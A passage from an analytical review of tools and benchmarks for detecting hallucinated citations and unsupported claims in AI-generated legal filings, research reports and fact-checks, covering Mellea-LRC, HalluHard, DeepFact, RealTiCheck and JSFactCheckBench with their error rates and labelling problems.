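Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (October 2026) introduced a free program, Mellea-LRC, that also attempts the third test. It extracts the case citations from a filing and checks whether each one is authentic, then whether it supports the filing's text. Two master's students, Adrian Lozada and Di Wu, built it on Mellea, an IBM framework for making language models more predictable. A developer writes rules for the model's output as ordinary code, and Mellea reruns the model until the output satisfies them.

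Such rules can ensure that an answer has the right form, for instance by requiring every verdict to include a quotation. The third test still depends on the model's judgement, because the rules can't ensure that the model has understood the quotation.

The team tested Mellea-LRC on 26 public court filings that contained false citations. The program can process a filing in about eight minutes, which is fast enough for routine use. Georgia Tech calls it accurate but doesn't give its recall or false alarm rate, so a lawyer cannot yet tell how far to trust a clean result. Others can use the team's released test data to measure both rates, but they would also need ordinary filings without false citations, because a checker in daily use will mostly process those.

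RealityCheck uses AI to check quotations. It looks for the quoted words in the cited decision, assesses whether they support the argument and labels each citation green, yellow or red. Above the Law describes the process but gives no error rates.

A book published in May 2026 shows how false quotations can get past a human fact-checker. The filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to research *The Future of Truth*, which is about how AI affects the concept of truth. By his account, he marked the claims that came from AI and sent them to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Five days after publication, The New York Times asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he confirmed the next evening that AI had hallucinated them.

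The errors varied. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected that a quotation attributed to her misrepresented her views on emotion. Rosenbaum cited a book by the journalist Meredith Broussard for a remark she had made in an interview, an error that searching the book would have exposed. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although he said it did not misrepresent him. A search that accepts near matches might have missed the invented words.

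Rosenbaum told Ars Technica that the fact-checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". Ars Technica reporter Kyle Orland pointed out that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied direct quotations word for word. That is reasonable when the author works from transcripts, but not when the quotations come from a chatbot's answers. The remedy is to compare every quotation with its original. Editors at Wired said they had verified every quotation in the excerpt they published.

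### When the law is real but the answer is wrong

Legal research systems can avoid most invented sources by searching a collection of real law and having a language model answer from the passages they find. This method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), does not ensure that answers pass the third test. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) assessed commercial tools, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. UNC Law Library reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33% from this assessment.

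*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) analysed eight experimental systems. Each combined a search method, either BM25 (which matches words) or E5 (which matches meaning), with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code. The paper split the answers into claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

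GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest error rate per claim. On the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims failed, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one failed claim, mostly because its answers were long, averaging 17.9 claims. Half of the 30 faulty answers had only one failed claim, so a reviewer who saw a verdict for each claim would have little to correct. The worst system on these questions, Llama 3.1 8B with E5, had at least one failed claim in 48.3% of its answers.

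Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which is supposed to count only contradicted claims, but it is inconsistent with the rate that also counts unsupported claims. On the civil code, 8.3% of the answers from GPT-5 with BM25 contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, yet 16.6% contained a contradicted one. The second figure cannot be larger if every answer with a contradicted claim is also counted in the first. Perhaps the researchers compared claims with the retrieved passages for one rate and with the expert's answer for the other. The finding that GPT-5 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4 depends on the strict rate, so it should also be treated with caution.

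The researchers then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert and concluded that the earlier patterns held. The Llama systems remained among the worst. But on the civil code, the share of faulty answers from GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 8.3%, the lowest in the first test, to 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. The first test would therefore have been a poor basis for a law firm to choose that system.

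On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems gave faulty answers more often when the question had a false premise than when it was general. For GPT-5 with BM25, the share of faulty answers rose from 15.6% to 30.8%. One false-premise question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry, although the GDPR contains no such requirement. An answer that accepts the premise can still cite a real article of the GDPR, so looking up the citation would not reveal the error.

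### HalluHard: separate scores for references and content

HalluHard separately measures how often models cite bad references and how often they misstate what good references say. It has 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each question starts a conversation with two follow-up questions, and the model has to cite sources for its factual claims. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks for invented software packages and functions instead.

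In the other three subjects, the judge extracts claims with their citations and searches the web in up to five rounds. It downloads full texts, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant passages. A language model then checks whether the cited work exists and its details are correct, and separately whether the content supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

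SAFE uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns. Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the supporting evidence is deep inside a paper, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. To compare the two programs, they had two postgraduate students label about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took about ten hours.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
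|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard's judge with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |

Both programs did better on references than on content. Reading full texts seems to help, but the six-point advantage over SAFE amounts to about seven of the 120 claims. HalluHard's judge still disagreed with the students on about one content verdict in eight. Its word limit may explain some of these disagreements, since the program can leave out the part of the paper that contains the supporting passage.

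The next table shows the share of claims that failed on questions about research papers. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the largest share of hallucinated claims that a perfect reference lookup could have caught.

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Either failed | Most a lookup could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 12% |
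| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 24% |

Web search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references but left many more claims that the cited source did not support. A lookup therefore catches a smaller share of a model's errors once the model can search, even though it makes fewer. The same may be happening in court filings as lawyers adopt better tools. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the unsupported claims to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found.

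These rates are much higher than the 1.0% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking's biographies, but the two tests measure different things. HalluHard's questions cover details of specialised works, and a true statement fails if the cited source does not contain it. The models are also about a year old. On the legal questions, search lowered Opus 4.5's rate from 44.8% to 33.0% but left GPT-5.2's about the same, at 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

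Asking the same model again is a poor way to confirm a reference. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues think models build on their earlier mistakes, which remain in the input for each later reply.

They also asked 350 short questions, some about invented papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer when the work did not exist and were more likely to guess when it was obscure. Obscure works are also the most likely to be missing from a database. If a work flagged "not found" turns out to be real, the person checking it should still read it, because the claim attached to it may be a guess.

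## DeepFact: checking research reports that go beyond their cited sources

A research agent is a program that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why comparing each claim with its cited source is not enough to check such a report. Some claims combine several papers, so no single passage supports them. Many claims have no citation. A cited paper may also be outdated, disputed or chosen because it suits the argument, so a claim can match its source and still conflict with other research.

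DeepFact gives an example from SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims labelled against paper abstracts. SciFact marks as true the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, based on an abstract that found no increase. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. They cover a wider range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so they may not contradict a claim about serious events. But a reader worried about the drugs' effect on the heart would want to know about these studies, and a checker limited to the cited abstract cannot find them.

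Agents also lose citations while writing. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems in which some language-model agents summarise web pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, while the agent that wrote the notes in Nvidia's AI-Q made them in 70.8%.

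The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the orchestrator's material supported the sentence but the citations were missing or incomplete. A check against the citations flags both kinds, so it can reject a true claim that has support elsewhere.

*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public research agents, found that 12.5% of statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were unsupported, compared with 97.5% from the worst agent.

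### How DeepFact-Eval works

DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, searches the wider literature whether or not a claim has a citation. It takes one sentence at a time and labels it "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive". A sentence fails if any part of it fails.

1. **Context.** The program reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means, for example which trial "the study" refers to.
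2. **Broad queries.** It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different directions.
3. **Document summaries.** It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper language model summarises them.
4. **Detailed questions.** For each document, it writes questions about details that matter to the claim but may be missing from the summary.
5. **Repeat or answer.** If the evidence is insufficient, it returns to step 2, for at most two passes in total. Otherwise it gives a verdict and a written rationale.

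The detailed questions are the main difference from SAFE, which judges claims by short search extracts. Suppose a report states that persistence was the primary factor in how well 245 Duolingo users understood a spoken language. A summary of the study might mention only that persistent learners scored better. A question about other factors would reveal that motivation and age also mattered.

Sometimes the questions do not go far enough. DeepFact-Eval accepted a sentence that listed Natural Questions, a well-known test set, among sets whose questions need several steps of reasoning. It confirmed that the cited paper used Natural Questions but missed that most researchers treat the set's questions as single-step. It also accepted a claim that researchers had proposed a model trained specially to judge long texts, because the claim appeared in a paper. That paper was describing the work of other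 people, who had used existing models.

### Results and cost

Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on DeepFact-Bench, a collection of report sentences that specialists had labelled. The test portion has 621 sentences from 15 reports in five fields, including public health and control theory. For scoring, the researchers merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported".

DeepFact-Eval was right 83.4% of the time, 27.5 points more than SAFE and 14.3 points more than GPTResearcher, an open-source research agent that the team repurposed as a checker. The size of the lead over GPTResearcher is uncertain because there were only 15 reports, and the researchers' 95% interval runs from about 7 to 23 points.

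The published precision and recall measure how well each program recognises supported sentences. The two middle columns below, calculated from these figures, show the share of unsupported sentences each program flagged and the share of supported ones it wrongly flagged. Every program ran on GPT-4.1 except in the last row.

| Program | Accuracy | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
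| VeriScore | 52.5% | about 77% | 63% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% | negligible |
| GPTResearcher | 69.1% | about 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | about 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 5 | 77.9% | about 61% | 12% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | 76.3% | about 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8% | not reported |

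SAFE caught about as many errors as DeepFact-Eval but rejected most of the correct sentences. Around 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that approved everything would have been more accurate than SAFE or VeriScore. GPTResearcher came close to approving everything and missed almost four in five errors.

SAFE scored lower partly because of how the researchers combined its verdicts. They counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any of the sentence's atomic claims, so false alarms accumulated as they do with HallDetect's strict rule. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well SAFE judges individual claims taken from research reports.

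At $1.16 a claim, checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. The lite version reduces this to about $63 by checking related claims in groups of ten and sharing the evidence within each group. But it catches just over half of the errors, compared with about three-quarters for the full version. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, though almost all of it comes from missing more errors. Someone who wants to find hallucinations would do better to run the full version on the most important claims than the lite version on all of them.

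### The study of specialists

These scores depend on the accuracy of the labels, so Huang and colleagues also tested the labelers. The labelers were PhD students who had published as first authors in their field. Each wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three research agents, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. At three reports each, the 15 test reports would have come from only five students.

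The researchers hid claims with known answers among the real ones. They made the unsupported claims by planting errors in sentences from the reports, modelled on mistakes that research agents make. The exaggerated claim about persistence was one of these. Another swapped the author names on two papers about antibiotic resistance, crediting each paper with the other's finding. A third changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes (ARGs) from "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. The supported claims were narrow and had a citation, and both a language model and a person confirmed that the cited source backed them up.

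The test set was meant to have one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. It ended up with 143 hidden claims, 120 of them planted errors. The specialists knew that the task included hidden tests and full payment depended on passing them. Without a verifier's help, they labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence.

### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called Audit-then-Score, in which every label stays open to challenge. Each benchmark entry contains a claim, the report it came from, a label giving the verdict on the claim, and a rationale. A new verifier, the challenger, checks all the claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it must submit its own verdict and a rationale with evidence. An auditor compares the two rationales and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger. The challenger's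 score, calculated only after the audit, is the share of its verdicts that match the revised labels.

According to one report in the benchmark, the PILLAR trial found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. Suppose a specialist first marks this claim as supported because other trials have reported similar preferences. A challenger disagrees, noting that a trial register lists December 2025 as the expected completion date and that the press release cited in the report doesn't mention PILLAR or the 75%. The specialist finds this evidence stronger than the original reasoning and changes the verdict to "contradicted".

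The sequence of events is invented, but the two findings come from the benchmark's rationale for this claim. The first finding is weak, because researchers can publish interim results before a trial ends. If a later challenger found such results, the auditor could reopen the verdict. If the benchmark stored only the word "contradicted", nobody would have a reason to check the claim again.

In the first round, the specialists labeled claims without assistance. In the next three, they audited SmolAgents (a general-purpose agent), then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 86.0% and 90.9% after successive audits. The number of claims needing their attention fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182, and the three audits together took about a third of the total time.

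Specialists may not need to audit every disagreement. When the researchers recalculated the results as if specialists had reviewed a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when they reviewed a quarter.

### Were the specialists poor checkers?

The experts' 60.8% accuracy depends heavily on the mix of hidden claims. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, more than the experts did even after the first audit. The figure mainly measures how often they noticed a planted error. They caught between 53% and 73% of these errors, depending on their accuracy on the 23 supported claims, which Huang and colleagues do not report separately. Their accuracy could be considerably higher on an ordinary report, where most claims are correct.

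There is good evidence that the task was hard. In a pilot study, a single claim could take hours to check, and annotators' attention declined over long sessions. They were slower and less reliable even when the subject was only slightly outside their specialty, such as a different branch of language-model research. The whole project took a little over 400 hours of expert time. Even if all of that had gone into the test set, the first round would have allowed only about 25 minutes per claim, and noticing that findings have been swapped between two papers requires opening both.

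The specialists seem to have had the necessary knowledge. About a month later, the researchers showed them the hidden claims and explained how each had been made, and the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Agreeing with an answer is easier than finding it, but such high agreement makes it unlikely that faulty test claims caused the low score.

The study has no comparison group. Nobody rechecked the claims without a verifier's help or had twice as long for the first round. Some of the rise to 90.9% may therefore come from checking a second time or from knowing the reports better. The results support a narrower conclusion, that specialists who check long reports alone and with limited time miss between a quarter and a half of subtle errors without realising it.

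### Can a persuasive rationale mislead an auditor?

An auditor may accept a wrong verdict if the argument for it is fluent. Huang and colleagues tracked what happened to each hidden claim when the specialists saw an agent's verdict. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, which match the result of the first audit.

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Correct after the audit |
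|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 32 of 40 good corrections and 4 of 23 bad ones, so they were not simply deferring to the agent. However, 23 cases are few, and the agent was the weakest of the three. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may come with more convincing rationales. As the last row shows, an error also stays in the benchmark when the specialist and the agent both make it, because there is no disagreement to audit.

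Studies of non-specialists are less reassuring. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 70% of the answers were correct. One group saw the full article, another saw three retrieved passages, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. People who saw only the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for those who saw the full article and 64.7% for those who saw the passages. These rates and the groups' overall accuracy imply that people caught about 40% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 74% with the article and 81% with the passages.

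That test was harsh because the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, right or wrong, and the people reading its explanations could not open the article. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) presented the evidence alongside the verdict. Its 208 participants did not rely on the system significantly more when it also gave an explanation, but they still followed its advice in about 36% of the cases where it was wrong.

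Showing people arguments for and against an answer may also help them judge it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and maths problems that they could not solve themselves, along with a model's answers, half of which were correct. People accepted 57.3% of the answers without an explanation, 66.0% with an argument in favour, and 57.3% with arguments for and against. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly when they saw both arguments, compared with 53.8% without an explanation. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

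Audit-then-Score resembles this two-sided arrangement, since the auditor compares rival rationales and can open the sources. Its auditors also know the field. They are probably misled less often than the participants in these experiments, but only the hidden claims measure this directly. For the other 478 test claims, the main evidence is that specialists gave the same verdict about a month later 92.7% of the time. They could see all the agents' rationales at that point, so a persuasive mistake could have misled them twice.

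### How labels change a verifier's score

DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three audits, which gave it a chance to correct labels that differed from its verdicts, while SAFE, VeriScore and GPTResearcher had no such chance. Some of DeepFact-Eval's lead may therefore come from its influence on the labels. The planted errors avoid this problem because their labels were fixed in advance, but they make up less than a fifth of the test.

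Tests on other collections give a partial check. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 SciFact labels, an accuracy of 84.6%. In 12 of those cases, the abstract did not justify SciFact's label. For example, SciFact marked as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, although the abstract had ruled out a convincing link only for common variants. Specialists could settle 10 of the other 17 cases, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 4. Huang and colleagues extrapolate from this to an accuracy of 94.7%. That is probably too high because, as with OpenAI's grader, reviewing only the disagreements misses cases where the label and the grader are both wrong.

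Bad labels can also change which verifier looks best, as the AtomCite audit showed. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine verifiers. They, too, looked for errors only where a language model disagreed with the label, which may have favoured the large models that overtook MiniCheck.

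Consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) studied tests in which a model answers a question and a program labels the answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. For example, a model asked where the 2024 Summer Olympics took place might reply "Paris, which also hosted in 1924" when the reference answer is "Paris". A faithfulness label marks the true addition as an error, but a factual label does not.

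The researchers had one person label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two people's chance-corrected agreement was 0.81. Several programs then labelled the same answers. When the prompt asked about faithfulness, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it was between 0.62 and 0.78. A separate test with GPT-5-mini confirmed that the improvement came from the change of question, not the longer instructions.

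The choice of labels can change a verifier's score substantially. When labeling Mistral 7B's 300 answers for faithfulness, GPT-5.4 marked 144 as hallucinated that the human had judged correct. A verifier that matched the human on every answer would therefore score 52% against those labels, but 81% against GPT-5.4's factual labels.

An entailment model produced the most lopsided labels, flagging about 94% of the correct answers when its only source was the short reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the opposite problem with ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that researchers often use to label answers automatically. ROUGE missed many hallucinations that people recognised.

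A more capable model does not necessarily solve this. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels under both prompts (agreement was about 0.7 or higher throughout), while GPT-5.4 took the faithfulness prompt far more literally. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders state which kind of error their labels describe and check a sample by hand. Their study covers only short answers, but the ADHD claim raises the same problem for research reports, because its label may depend on whether it is checked against the cited abstract or everything published since.

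## RealTiCheck and JSFactCheckBench: claims with little or changing evidence

A program that searches the web may find many pages and still be unable to tell whether a claim is true. This morning's news may rest on a single report, and the exact time of a baseball player's birth may never have been published. Other claims have plenty of evidence, but it comes from pages written in different years that contradict each other. RealTiCheck is a program for checking claims less than a day old. JSFactCheckBench is a test set that shows how often people could reach a verdict using web pages.

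### How RealTiCheck checks a new claim

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a program for fact-checkers who have only hours to judge a claim. It searches the web for related news reports, uses language models for narrowly defined steps, and combines the evidence into a verdict of supported or not supported. It has no separate label for a claim that no newspaper has covered yet.

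RealTiCheck accepts a claim if the share of the evidence supporting it reaches a set threshold. If three of eight related reports support a claim, it passes at a threshold of 25% but fails at 75%, and it would also fail a majority vote. Arya and colleagues were surprised to find that majority voting often did worse than a threshold. One likely reason is that early reports on an event leave out most of the details, so even a true claim gets few votes.

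The choice of evidence pages also affected performance on existing test sets. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, restricting it to relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. RealTiCheck's macro-F1 on these test sets was 0.81, higher than that of comparable earlier systems.

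### Seven fact-checkers and 174 new claims

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 claims over six days. Each claim was less than 24 hours old, and the researchers compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with what the professionals concluded from the evidence available at the time.

At a threshold of 75%, the professionals agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts. They had not found support for the other claims it accepted, about one in eight. At a threshold of 25%, RealTiCheck accepted claims more readily, and its F1 for supported claims was 0.83. How good that score is depends on the share of claims that had support, because a program that accepted every claim would score 0.57 if 40% had support and 0.82 if 70% did.

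Arya and colleagues suggest the strict setting for routine work and a more inclusive one for high-stakes events, when missing a supported claim may be harmful. The strict setting is better for checking a language model's output because people will rely on the claims that pass.

When the fact-checkers were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 reached 0.87, so it departed from their verdicts more often when they disagreed with one another. Such disagreement is rare on older claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 749 claims that two American fact-checking sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, had both examined. After adjusting for small differences in the sites' rating scales, it found one conflicting verdict. But both sites had chosen to examine those claims and had taken the time to publish an article on each, so the comparison leaves out claims that neither could settle.

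Fact-checkers also rarely publish articles confirming that something is true. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 8% of verdicts in a collection of 118,112 claims from 39 organisations rated the claim true, although about half of the posts that users asked the chatbot Grok to check were accurate. A program that searches for existing fact-checks will therefore find one much more often for a famous falsehood than for an ordinary correct statement, which it has to confirm by gathering evidence itself.

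### What "not enough information" meant in JSFactCheckBench

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues introduced JSFactCheckBench in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026). They collected two answers from a pool of eleven language models to each of 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A small model split the answers into atomic claims and rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. Three professional annotators then judged every claim using web pages that a search program had gathered in advance.

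The table shows how they labelled the 1,913 claims. The examples come from the dataset and the annotators' guidelines, some of them reworded.

| Label | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% | Nobody has announced a decision to abolish the ¥1.1 million gift tax exemption in 2024. |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% | Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% | Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994. |
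| Unevaluable | 175 | 9.1% | The government should be more transparent. |

About one in five of the claims that the annotators could settle was wrong. The models that wrote the answers date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably do better. Only two of the 1,913 claims (0.1%) had no candidate page, and the others had more than nine on average. When the annotators labelled a claim "not enough information", they therefore almost always had pages to read but could not decide from them.

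If one annotator found decisive evidence and the other two did not, the claim received that annotator's verdict rather than the undecided label. Undecided claims were about as common among direct answers to the question (29%) as among side remarks (28%), so they were not limited to minor details.

Even so, a longer search would probably have settled some of them. The program ran only one query per claim, written by an 8-billion-parameter model. It discarded PDFs, the format of many government reports and scientific papers, because reading documents dozens of pages long would have taken too many resources. The annotators could not follow links or use pages behind a paywall. Similarly, in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a program that consulted a structured database and then the web found valid evidence for some of FEVER's Wikipedia claims labeled "not enough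 information", and expert annotators confirmed this.

FActScore and VeriScore merge undecided claims with refuted ones. A perfect checker that did the same would flag 809 of the 1,738 claims that received one of the first three labels, or 47%, although the annotators had shown only 250 of those 809 to be wrong. A reader who took every flag for an error would think the answers far worse than the evidence shows. Accepting the undecided claims instead would let through 559 statements that three people had failed to confirm. Anyone deciding what to do with each claim therefore needs a separate rule for the undecided ones.

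Annotators marked a claim that something had not happened as supported if none of the candidate pages mentioned the event. The guidelines give the example that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. The rule is sensible for an event that newspapers would certainly have reported. But the opposite claim, that the agency did make the announcement, would apparently count as undecided on the same pages, since nothing in them contradicts it. If the lack of any mention is enough to support the first claim, it should also be enough to refute the second.

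The model that split the answers was supposed to produce only claims that evidence could verify, yet all three annotators rejected 175 of them as unevaluable because they were opinions, hypothetical statements or remarks by the model about itself. The share is similar to the 8% of non-claims in the VeriScore audit. Some of the rejected claims need only a number to become checkable. "Japan allocates a large budget to scholarships for international students" depends on what the reader considers large, and replacing "a large budget" with "22.2 billion yen" would fix this.

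### The reference date, the allowlist and the cost

Each label in JSFactCheckBench applies to a stated date, usually the day the researchers collected the evidence for that claim. Without a date, a claim like "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true when an annotator checks it but false when a verifier does, and the verifier is then marked wrong for giving the current answer. Answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. For 21 of the 85, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, they can change within a year.

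A model that is told the date may not use it. Niwa and colleagues tested six models with and without the date. For one small model, Llama 3.1 Swallow, stating the date raised macro-F1 from 0.458 to 0.521 when the model had several pages to choose from. For three others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, it made no significant difference. The date is still worth storing with every verdict, because a person who rereads the verdict a year later will need it.

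The annotators could use only pages from an allowlist of 1,397 web domains, which the researchers fixed before searching. It covers four groups:

- domains that Japan's registry issues only to verified bodies, such as government offices, universities and companies
- members of the newspaper publishers' association
- companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice in its articles on politics, disasters and similar subjects

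A blocklist, which some other test sets use, admits bad sites that nobody has banned, while an allowlist excludes good sites that nobody has added. An allowlist also covers whole domains, although one domain can hold both careful statistics and advertising. This is a particular concern with company sites, which Niwa and colleagues accept partly because stock exchange rules govern what listed companies state about their own products. In the migraine example, though, the manufacturer would presumably call the drug a breakthrough on its website, and a checker that accepted the domain would treat that as evidence.

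Labelling cost about $7.50 per claim, for three annotators who spent roughly three minutes each. DeepFact's specialists sometimes needed hours for one claim. The annotators were faster partly because claims about ambulance fees are simpler than claims about research, and partly because they had at most ten pages to read and could stop early. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. These two people were given the passage behind the original judgement, so their agreement shows that the passages were clear, but not that a second search would have found the same ones.

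### When models have to choose the source

The six models judged each claim under four conditions: with no evidence, with the deciding passage, with a long extract from the page that contained it, and with short extracts from up to ten candidate pages. In the last condition, the extract from the right page always included the deciding passage, so the models only had to recognise it. The table gives macro-F1 when the models saw only the claim, without a date. Random guessing scores 0.313.

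| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | One page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3 Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral Nemo Japanese | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

When the models were given the deciding passage, the best and worst were 0.08 apart. When they were given up to ten pages, the gap grew to 0.25. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did almost as well when they had to choose among pages, while Llama 3.1 Swallow did hardly better than it had from memory. A company that compares verifiers on a test that supplies the right passage might therefore choose the cheapest model, only for it to fail once connected to a search engine.

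Real searches are harder than this test because the right page may not be among the results. No model scored above 0.78 in any version of the test, even when given the deciding passage. Most of the errors in that condition must come from reading and judgement, so better searching would not fix them.

Adding the original question and the full answer hurt performance more than adding pages did, at least for the four smaller models. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of the claims as supported when given only the claim and the passage. That share rose to 93% when it was also given the full answer, although it had been instructed to use the answer only to resolve references such as pronouns. It seems to have treated a fluent answer as evidence for its own contents. Performance fell much less for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5. OpenAI's grader can therefore probably give o3 the whole response safely, but with a small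 verifier it is safer to rewrite each claim to stand alone and leave the answer out.

All six models were also less accurate on main claims, the ones that directly answer the question. Annotators had marked each claim as a main claim, a side remark or irrelevant. The figures below are for models that received the right page.

| Model | Main claims | Side remarks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
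| Llama 3.1 Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 3.6 |
| Mistral Nemo Japanese | 64.8% | 72.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 10.0 |

The gap was statistically significant for Llama, Mistral and Sonnet 5. The questions may explain it, because they came from misleading information. A main claim therefore usually addresses the point that had confused people, while a side remark may state something that nobody disputes. The mix of labels does not explain the gap, because main claims and side remarks had nearly the same proportions of supported, refuted and undecided claims.

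Side remarks outnumber main claims by about two and a half to one, so an overall score mostly reflects accuracy on side remarks. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but among the four best models it was the least accurate on main claims. Someone checking extracted trial data should therefore measure the verifier's accuracy separately on the claims that matter most, such as doses and outcomes.

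### Pages that repeat the error

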